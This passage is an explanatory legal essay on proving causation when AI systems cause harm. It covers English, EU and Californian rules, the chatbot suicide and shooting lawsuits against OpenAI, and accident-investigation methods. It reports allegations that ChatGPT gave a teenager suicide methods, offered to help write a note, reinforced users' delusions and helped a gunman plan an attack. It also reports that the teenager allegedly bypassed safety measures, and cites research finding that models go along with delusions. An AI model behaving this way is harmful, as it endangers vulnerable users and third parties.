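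The judges in *Arch* imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each of them a cause. They held that each case of Covid was likewise an equally effective cause of the national restrictions, and the insurers had to pay. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Landmark UK business interruption case* describes the decision as a clear rejection of the but-for test in many cases with concurrent causes. Slaughter and May (2021) note that the decision also overturned *Orient-Express Hotels*, an earlier ruling about a hotel damaged in a hurricane. Lords Hamblen and Leggatt, who wrote the leading judgment in *Arch*, had both ruled the other way in the hotel case, one as a judge and the other as an arbitrator.

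Suppose twenty firms' trading agents act on the same false report and their sales crash a market, though sales by any thirteen of them would have been enough to crash it. The reasoning in *Arch* would make each agent's selling a cause. But the Court was deciding what the parties to an insurance policy had agreed to cover. A trading firm sued for negligence has made no such agreement with the people it harmed, so a judge might want a better reason for making it pay.

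### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on AI

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on who is liable under English private law for unintended harms caused by AI. The statement doesn't bind courts, but it is likely to influence them because they have decided very few cases on the subject.

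The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks the but-for test can generally cope with AI. According to Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce sees evidence as the main difficulty, since a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what it would have done under different conditions. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that such problems are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields.

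Lawyers suggest several ways to fill gaps in the evidence. Experts could experiment with the system, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. If a developer should have recorded the inputs and didn't, a court could judge the patient's evidence generously and the developer's critically. In *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the barrister Anirudh Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) and finds in that case a principle of "claimant benevolence" for when the defendant's own breach made proof difficult. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises anyone expecting a dispute to find out early whether audit logs and testing records exist and how to preserve them.

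Even a generous court can draw only limited inferences from missing logs. It can infer that the tool gave the scan a score just under the threshold, but it can't sensibly infer that the tumour was treatable.

If such methods fail, the authors think a court might extend *Fairchild* to AI because its "black box" nature can make the right counterfactual impossible to show. That is hard to reconcile with their own point about experiments, and with *Rehman*. Murray and Crawford would advise claimants to plead the rule only for mesothelioma. A&O Shearman note that no court has applied it outside personal injury, so a business that lost money through an AI system would be asking a court to extend the rule both to AI and to financial loss.

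Others doubt that English law is as ready as the statement suggests. In March, while the statement was still a draft, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said that the law on AI harms needed more clarity (Cross 2026, *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*). In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, even Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised the drafters, counts causation among the hardest questions when a system's decisions are opaque.

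### Three readings of the same rule

The final statement added a discussion of material contribution, concluding that there is no reason in principle to exclude it from AI cases. Lawyers have summarised the rule in ways that lead to different results. Mandagere limits it to harms that involve several wrongdoers and would not have occurred but for their *collective* actions. Mishcon de Reya describes contributions that were each neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) refers to wrongdoers who contribute to a harm that "would have occurred in any event".

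These differ for the missed flag and the unopened list if both the maker and the hospital were negligent. A case to compare is three factories that each discharge four tonnes of waste into a river where eight tonnes will kill the fish.

| Reading | Missed flag, unopened list | Three factories | Untreatable tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandagere | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Mishcon de Reya | Not covered, since each failure was sufficient | Covered | Not covered, since neither failure contributed |
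| Mills & Reeve | Covered | Covered | Covered, if taken literally |

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. If the threshold is ten tonnes and each plant discharges six, each discharge is an ordinary but-for cause and nobody needs a special rule. If the threshold is five tonnes, either discharge alone is enough to cross it.

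Mishcon de Reya's version can't apply to these two plants at any threshold, because if the first plant's discharge was unnecessary, the second plant's must have been sufficient. There must be at least three contributors for each to be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Mandagere's reading explains the example best and separates the treatable tumour from the untreatable one. Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the Supreme Court recently endorsed material contribution as a general principle, but neither names the decision. *Arch* is a plausible candidate, because each person pushing the bus was also neither necessary nor sufficient. If it is the decision, the endorsement comes from a case with no wrongdoers and leaves open whether a negligent toolmaker should pay when the radiologist's failure alone was enough to cause the harm.

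### The European Union's presumptions

The EU has changed who must prove causation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the injured person therefore need not show that the maker was careless. English strict liability for defective products, by contrast, probably doesn't cover standalone software, though the Law Commission is reviewing this.

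Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so a tool that a hospital installed in 2025 may fall outside the new rules. A substantial modification, including one made by a software update or an AI system's continued learning, can make an older product count as new. National courts will apply the new directive alongside their own rules of evidence.

Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof with two routes to a presumption of causation.

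1. The claimant has established that the product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
2. Despite any evidence the maker has disclosed, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

The second route can also create a presumption of defect, or of both defect and causation. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, name machine learning as a possible source of complexity and would spare claimants from explaining how an AI system works. How much this helps claimants depends on the country's usual standard of proof. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so it helps claimants there considerably to have to show only that the fact is likely. The change would have made much less difference in England, where claimants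 already have to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

The maker can rebut either presumption. It can dispute that proof was excessively difficult, or produce evidence that the defect did not cause this harm. For example, the tool's log might show that the scan's score was so low that the tool would not have flagged it even with a proper threshold.

Now suppose the log shows that a proper threshold would have caught the tumour, but the radiologist never opened the list. Under Article 13, a maker's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also caused the damage. This helps the patient only if the defect was a cause, and the directive doesn't define causation. When the radiologist reads every scan independently, both misses are but-for causes and the maker must pay in full. When the hospital relies on the list, the maker will argue that the defect was not a cause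 and so Article 13 doesn't apply.

The answer then depends on national law. The Principles of European Tort Law, non-binding rules that a group of scholars published in 2005, treat each of several activities as a cause if each alone would have caused the damage at the same time. A court could hold the maker liable if it followed this approach and extended it to omissions, but not if it applied a strict but-for test, even though the presumption had favored liability.

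In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to deal with negligence claims. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone injured by a hospital's careless *use* of a sound AI tool can therefore rely only on national law.

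### California and the American Law Institute

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't change the but-for test, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, a toolmaker whose AI failed to raise a flag can still argue that nobody would have read it.

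The American Law Institute began work in 2024 on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. Courts are free to ignore such principles, but judges often follow the institute's work, as the Massachusetts court did in *Doull*.

### Dividing the loss among wrongdoers

Once a court has found several causes, it has to decide who pays how much. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything from any one wrongdoer, who must then recover the others' shares from them. If one wrongdoer is bankrupt or can't be found, the other defendants cover its share. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, and the victim bears that risk. Florida uses several liability for most negligence and product claims, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages for the Key Largo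 crash.

In England, a hospital owes its patients duties that it can't pass on to a supplier, so it may have to compensate a patient harmed by a defective diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that it could then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, unless its contract with the developer prevents this. The hospital might not have to wait for a patient to make a claim. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that a housebuilder could seek a contribution from its structural engineers after repairing unsafe buildings, although no owner had won a judgment against it (discussed in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court addresses recoverability of voluntarily incurred loss in negligence*). By analogy, a hospital that recalled and treated patients at its own expense might recover some of the cost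 from the developer.

If the injured person was also careless, a court can reduce the damages to the extent it thinks "just and equitable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's example of a user who fails to step in when errors first appear. Such carelessness can reduce liability but never remove it. Judges set the reduction by weighing fault as well as causal contribution.

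### Real victims and harms the developer did not cause

Developers have stronger grounds for objecting to some of these devices than to others. When the maker and the hospital were both careless and the tumour was treatable, a strict but-for test leaves the patient with nothing, although he would have lived if both had been careful. Making them share one payment compensates a real victim. If a power cut had kept the radiologist from opening the list, the case for payment is much weaker, because the patient would have died even if everyone had been careful. Mandagere's reading rightly distinguishes these two cases.

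Rules for uncertain causation are different, because they will sometimes make a developer pay for a harm it did not contribute to. The House of Lords declined to adopt one in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had negligently dismissed a cancerous lump under Malcolm Gregg's arm, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. The court rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured anyway and English law does not compensate for the lost chance of a cure.

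Suppose an AI tool causes the same delay for 100 such patients. Prompt treatment would have cured 42, and late treatment cures 25. Assuming the delay helped nobody, the tool's defect accounts for 17 of the 75 who are not cured, but no one can tell which 17.

| Rule | Who recovers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | None of the 75 | The maker pays nothing for 17 harms |
| Full liability for increased risk | All 75 | The maker pays for 58 harms it did not cause |
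| Liability in proportion to risk | All 75, at about 23 per cent each | The maker pays the equivalent of 17 full awards |

The ordinary rule can also make developers pay for harms they did not cause. If prompt treatment would have cured 80 of the 100 patients, the defect would account for 55 of the 75 failures. Each of the 75 patients could then prove causation on the balance of probabilities, and the developer would pay for 20 failures that would have happened anyway.

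Proportional liability gets the total right in both situations but gives every patient the wrong amount. That may be a poor trade-off for one doctor's mistake, but it is a better one for a tool used in hundreds of hospitals, because the maker repeats the same mistake many times and someone can measure how often it matters. A maker whose defect reduces many patients' chances but never shifts any one case past 50 per cent would otherwise have little financial reason to fix it. But the courts that use proportional shares have mostly kept them to asbestos and a few drugs, and after *Rehman*, English judges seem unlikely to extend them to AI on their own.

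The EU's presumptions are all-or-nothing, so they can produce the overpayment in the table's second row. Whether that is fair depends on who could have supplied the missing evidence. A maker decides what its tool records, so a court can fairly assume the worst about scores the maker chose not to keep. But the maker doesn't control the patient's medical records or know how often a radiologist opened a list. A death from a missed tumour is "typically consistent" with a bad threshold whether or not the tumour was treatable, so the presumption would leave the maker to prove that this tumour was untreatable. Article 9 also lets courts order claimants to disclose evidence, and a judge should use that power here before holding the maker to the presumption.

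## Harms that pass through a person's own decision

When a family alleges that a chatbot led someone to harm himself or another person, the harm depends on what that person decided to do after reading its messages. Applying the but-for test means working out what he would have decided if the messages had been different. The lawyers in the Key Largo case faced a similar problem over whether George McGee would have watched the road. But a car can brake even when the driver isn't looking, while a chatbot can change the outcome only by influencing the person it is talking to or by alerting someone else who might step in.

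### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people close to him, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note.

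OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management, the company said that Adam's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said he had told the chatbot that he had had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that, by his own account in the chats, he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and they had ignored him.

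Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT may have been a cause. He lacked the parental permission that the rules required, and OpenAI says he bypassed its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

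Only some of this bears on whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. The misuse argument is mostly about fault. If he got round the safety measures, and would have lived had he not, his doing so was a but-for cause of his death, but the design that let him do it may have been one too. Similarly, if the people who allegedly ignored him could have saved him by responding, that would not rule out the design as a but-for cause. The risk factors matter more, because OpenAI can use them to argue that he would have died anyway.

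The 100 prompts show that one safeguard was working, but the other messages could still have had an effect, since the same conversation can contain both a crisis line's number and encouragement to die. How much the prompts help OpenAI depends on the alleged defect. If the complaint were that ChatGPT should have mentioned crisis lines more often, 100 unsuccessful prompts would be good evidence that a few more would have changed nothing. But if ChatGPT should have refused to discuss methods, ended the conversation or alerted a parent, they suggest he needed one of those stronger measures.

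### What a different reply would have changed

An engineer who has the logs and the old model can repair a safeguard, feed in the same conversation and see what ChatGPT would have written next. But once one of ChatGPT's messages changes, the rest of the transcript no longer shows how the conversation would have gone, because the log contains Adam's replies only to what ChatGPT actually wrote. Volunteers or another model could play his part, but that would show how they respond, not how he would have.

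Some hypothetical fixes leave less uncertainty than others about what would have happened. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss methods, we would need to know whether he would have looked elsewhere, and whether the delay would have given the crisis time to pass. If it had ended the conversation, he might have talked to someone or opened a new chat.

After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when the company determines that a teenager may be in distress. If the but-for comparison assumes such an alert, the outcome depends less on Adam's state of mind, because another person could have intervened whatever he was thinking. His parents can testify about what they would have done. A court would have to allow for hindsight, but few parents would ignore such a message. OpenAI's claim that people had already ignored his requests for help is most relevant here if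 the company can show that his parents were among them.

### Earlier risk factors

Adam's history defeats the but-for claim only if it was enough to lead to his death at about that time without the alleged defect. A risk factor only makes a harm more likely. The systematic review *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) found that at most about 2 per cent of people who had harmed themselves died by suicide within a year, and somewhat more than 5 per cent within nine years. Most people with a serious history survive, so it would be a mistake to treat such a history as a sufficient cause.

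These averages don't show what would have happened to Adam, and his parents still have to show that he would probably have lived. But vulnerability can also make a chatbot's influence more important. A message that a healthy person would ignore may lead a vulnerable person to act, and in that case the person's history and the message belong to the same set of conditions that were together sufficient for the act. The law has long held wrongdoers liable for the harm they cause even when the victim was unusually vulnerable.

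One of the later suits lacks this complication. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. That removes one rival explanation but doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that more than half of the people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

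Some evidence suggests that the conversations affected how Mathias thought. His father said that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. Mathias also wrote about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. But Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, so some of the vocabulary may have come from the book.

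### The combined suits in San Francisco

In its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* of February 3, 2026, the Superior Court of California joined *Raine* with eleven other suits and paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's parents opposed it. Focal News reports that by December 1 there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and that a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take ChatGPT outside strict product liability. The families could still sue for negligence, but they need to prove causation under either theory.

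The court does not appear to have reached causation in any of these cases. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, most of the claims survived the first challenge, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI, and expects the results to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

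### The social media trial in Los Angeles

A Los Angeles jury has already answered a similar question about social media. In early 2026, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. told the jurors that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health when she was a child. Meta, which owns Instagram, pointed to her troubled home life and other sources of distress. Its lawyer asked jurors to imagine her life without Instagram but otherwise unchanged, which is the but-for test in everyday language.

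In March the jurors found that the negligence of both Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. They awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. An optional sentence in the instruction excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Trouble at home is therefore a defence only if it would have done the same damage without the apps.

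The verdict is of limited help to Adam's parents. A jury can find that an app worsened someone's distress and award damages for the difference, but because death doesn't come in degrees, his parents have to show that he would have lived.

According to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, social media companies and plaintiffs have argued about whether jurors in the next California trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A company needs such evidence to argue fairly that something else was enough to cause the harm. But jurors may also take it as a reason to blame the family, even if it explains only part of the harm.

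### General and specific causation

A claimant ordinarily has to prove both that a product can cause a certain kind of harm (general causation) and that it did so in this case (specific causation). As with the engine failures the ATSB examined, a study of many users doesn't by itself show what happened to one of them.

This division partly explains the appeal of combining the suits. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to combine them said that all eight original cases involved the same model, GPT-4o, and harms from April 2025 onwards. The families could share evidence about what GPT-4o can do to vulnerable users, but each would still have to prove what it did in their own case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. Governments may not need the same individual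 proof, because a state that accuses a company of misleading consumers generally doesn't have to show that the product caused any particular death.

Courts sometimes use general evidence to estimate the probability of specific causation. The relative risk, RR, is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people who don't use a product suffer some harm, against 15 in every 10,000 similar people who do. The relative risk is 1.5. Five of the 15 cases are extra, so if the product caused the extra cases and no others, the chance that it caused any one of the 15 is a third. In general,

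probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 non-users | Cases per 10,000 users | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

A civil claimant with no other evidence therefore needs a relative risk above 2, a threshold some American courts have adopted. The delayed cancer diagnoses in the previous section have a relative risk of 75/58, or about 1.29, which again gives 23 per cent.

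The formula gives the same probability for every user in the study, whether they asked for recipes or spent months talking about death. A claimant usually has other evidence, and chat logs could greatly raise or lower that probability.

### Harms that would have come later anyway

The formula can also be wrong about the average case. In *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose*, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (1999) warned that it can badly understate the probability when exposure makes a harm happen sooner. Suppose a product makes everyone who would eventually have developed an illness develop it a year earlier. A study that follows people long enough will count the same number of cases among users and non-users. The relative risk is then 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the product affected every case among users.

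In the example with 15 cases among users, the product may have hastened some or all of the ten that would have occurred anyway. The probability that it contributed to a given case, by causing or hastening it, could be anywhere from one third to 1, and a count of cases can't narrow that range. For a hastened case, a court would have to decide how much to award for the time lost.

Many suicidal crises pass. If a person would have survived his crisis and recovered without the chatbot, it would be misleading to say that the chatbot only brought his death forward, even if he had been at risk for years.

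The formula also assumes that the product doesn't protect anyone. Suppose a chatbot prevents four of the ten harms that would have occurred without it, and causes six others. That leaves 12 cases, so the relative risk is 1.2 and the formula gives 17 per cent as the share caused by the chatbot, when the true share is half. This could well happen with chatbots, since a conversation that harms one lonely person may help another.

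### Studies of chatbots, self-harm and delusions

Researchers don't yet seem to have a relative risk for suicide or psychosis that a court could put into the formula. Research published in 2025 and 2026 makes general causation plausible, especially for delusions, but doesn't show how often it happens.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people. The design of ChatGPT's replies therefore matters a great deal, but the number would probably be large even if ChatGPT harmed nobody, because people in distress look for someone to talk to.

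Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Those who used AI every day had roughly 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. If one treats this as a relative risk of 1.3 and assumes that AI use caused the increase, the probability of causation is 23 per cent, well short of the civil standard. The assumption that AI use caused the increase is itself too strong, since depression may lead people to use AI more.

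An experiment can avoid that problem only for what the researchers assign at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned a type of chatbot and a kind of conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the use. Researchers could not ethically assign people in crisis at random to a chatbot that encourages them to die.

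The evidence on delusions comes from clinical records and tests of the models. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians had no particular reason to ask about chatbots. But a note in a record doesn't establish what caused the delusion. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues ran scripted conversations with eight models and found that all of them tended to go along with a user's delusions to some degree. These tests measured what the models write, not how much a real person's beliefs would have changed.

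With numbers this weak, the families' best evidence is probably the conversations. If a log shows that someone expressed doubt, the chatbot argued him out of it and he then acted on what it wrote, that supports specific causation better than any of these surveys. A log in which his mood and plans stay the same whatever the chatbot writes would support OpenAI's defense.

### When a later human act breaks the chain

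Even if a family proves that the person would have lived but for the defect, the company can argue that his own decision was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of legal responsibility. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a Texas Law Review note, traces how American courts have weakened this defence. In one old case, a railway negligently spilled gasoline, which caught fire. The court held that the railway would not be liable if someone had lit the gasoline on purpose, but would be if a man had carelessly ignited it while lighting a cigar. Most courts now ask only whether the later act was foreseeable, even if it was a crime, though some still give crimes more weight.

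The defence is weakest when the later act is what the defendant was supposed to guard against. The note quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal. The hospital can't escape liability by pointing out that the patient took his own life.

California had a stricter rule for suicide in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). When a defendant was negligent, the suicide broke the chain of causation if the person could still understand and control what he was doing, but not if the negligence had caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress could be liable in either case. The rule gives families a reason to allege illness as well as bad advice. The lawyers' memorandum to the Superior Court of California attributes an "AI-related delusional disorder" to the person at the centre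 of each of the eight cases, including Adam Raine.

So much depends on whether a chatbot's maker is more like the hospital or a stranger. OpenAI never admitted Adam as a patient, and it can argue that a general-purpose product doesn't take on a hospital's duties. But the 100 prompts that help OpenAI on factual causation may hurt it on legal causation, because the system was evidently responding to signs of danger, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

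### Shootings and other harm to third parties

When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the decision that depended on the chatbot was the attacker's, not the victim's. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also invoked free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

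OpenAI's argument about what it knew concerns duty and foreseeability, so even if it fails, the widow will still have to show that without ChatGPT's help the shooting would probably not have happened, or would probably not have killed her husband. That is difficult if the gunman had already decided to act and could have found the same information elsewhere. Evidence that the conversations strengthened his resolve would help her more than evidence that they saved him time.

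In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge has let one suit proceed alongside a related state case. The judge ruled on whether the cases overlapped too much and did not address causation. Both deaths raise nearly the same factual question of whether he would have become violent without the alleged reinforcement. The legal question differs because his mother was an innocent victim of his crime, while he died by his own act.

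Seven suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, raise a different counterfactual. They allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). The flag makes it harder for OpenAI to say that it could not have known. For this claim, the families have to prove that the police would have received a report in time and acted on it effectively, not that different messages would have changed the shooter's mind. Police records of how officers handled similar reports, and of what they already knew about the shooter, could provide much of that evidence.

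## How accident investigators reconstruct causes

Accident investigators may start work before anyone knows whether there was a defect, whereas lawyers have usually settled on the defects they will allege by the time a crash reaches court. Investigators follow a fairly standard order. They secure the logs and physical evidence, build a timeline, propose causal links, test each link and then state their findings.

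Gaps in the evidence can distort later conclusions about an accident. On the night of October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. Within minutes of the crash, staff had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Based on what they knew, they drafted a note for reporters saying that the car had stopped completely right after hitting her. A 45-second video of the full event became available at 2:14 a.m., but no employee was notified until 6:28. Meanwhile, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved.

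A timeline puts events from different records on one clock, usually counted from the moment of impact. Investigators can use it to rule out a causal link, since a cause can't come after its effect, but they need a test to establish one.

### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, developed a method in the 1990s that makes the testing explicit. He and Karsten Loer described it in *Why-Because Analysis: Formal Reasoning About Incidents* (1998). The investigator starts with the accident, asks what led directly to it, and then asks the same about each answer. The answers form a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. It is not a single chain, because an event can have several causes and a cause can have several effects.

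The investigator then applies two tests:

1. The counterfactual test checks each arrow. If the supposed cause had not happened, and everything else had stayed as close as possible to what did happen, would the effect still have happened? If so, the arrow has to go.
2. The completeness test checks each event. Were all the factors with arrows into it enough, together, to bring it about? If not, something is missing.

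Michael Höhl and Ladkin applied the method to a 1993 accident in Warsaw, in which an airliner overran a wet runway and hit an earth bank. In *Analysing the 1993 Warsaw Accident with a WB-Graph* (1997), they concluded that the bank was one of the causes, though the official list had left it out.

In an overdetermined event, the but-for test excludes factors that the graph needs to pass the completeness test. When the hospital relies on the tool's list, neither the missed flag nor the unopened list is a but-for cause of the patient's death, so neither gets an arrow. The remaining factors are a treatable tumour and a hospital where nobody looks promptly at an unflagged scan. These don't guarantee a death, so the graph fails the completeness test. An investigator who gets this result has either overlooked a factor or found an overdetermined event. If the tumour was untreatable, the but-for test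 still excludes both failures, but the tumour is enough by itself to cause the death and the graph passes. Using both tests can therefore distinguish cases that the but-for test alone cannot.

They don't cover what to do next, however. Adding an event in between, "nobody saw a warning about this scan", only moves the problem down a level. That event passes the counterfactual test as a cause of the death, because the patient would have lived without it. But the missed flag and the unopened list are each enough to explain why nobody saw a warning. It is more accurate to draw both failures on the graph, mark each as sufficient on its own, and avoid calling either one necessary.

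Preemption gives investigators less trouble because they specify when each event happened. In the database example, the agent's action is a but-for cause of the data being lost *at noon*, regardless of what the disk would have done later. But anything that slightly shifts the time of an event then looks like a cause of it, including whatever delayed the agent from 11:59 to noon.

### What the NTSB means by "probable cause"

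The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must determine the "probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. Its statements of probable cause usually name several factors and rank some of them as contributing. Federal law bars every part of a Board report from evidence in civil suits for damages, though judges admit individual investigators' factual reports. The ban does not cover findings by NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and the Key Largo plaintiffs used its finding about Autopilot's controls.

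On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over when needed, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

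NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the software's capabilities and limitations first among the safety issues in the Tempe crash, but the probable cause statement doesn't mention them. The but-for test would not justify this omission. Herzberg would probably have lived if either the software or the driver had braked in time, so both failures were but-for causes, as when the tool and the radiologist independently missed the tumour.

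Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered into the area between the lanes of a highway and an exit ramp in Mountain View, California. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. This time the Board listed the automation first in its probable cause, citing Autopilot's steering "due to system limitations". It also cited Huang's failure to respond, which the Board attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and probably to a game on his phone. The Board listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

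One possible reason for the difference is that Autopilot steered Huang's car off course, whereas Uber's software failed to stop for a pedestrian. Another is that Uber was paying its driver to supervise a system everyone knew was unfinished. Either may justify the different emphasis in a safety report. But no causal test ranked these causes, so a reader who takes "probable cause" to mean the main cause and "contributing" to mean a lesser one will misread the findings.

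The Mountain View statement distinguishes more clearly between the crash and Huang's death. An earlier accident had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the state had not repaired it. The Board concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had worked. The unrepaired damage was therefore a but-for cause of his death but not of the crash, and the Board listed it separately, as contributing to the severity of his injuries.

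### Leveson's objection to chains of causes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that explaining accidents as chains of events misleads people. The investigator chooses where the chain begins, and too often stops at a broken part or at the last person to touch the system. In one of her examples, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, a common explanation was that a worker had washed out some pipes without inserting a disc to keep water away from a chemical tank. But the tank's refrigeration was off and other safety equipment was out of action. The worker's omission may have been necessary for the leak that night, but even if he had been more careful, some later mistake might well have led to a similar disaster.

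Leveson also points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. She wants investigators to ask who was supposed to control each hazard and why the controls were inadequate. In the Tempe crash, these questions lead quickly from the driver's phone to Uber's management.

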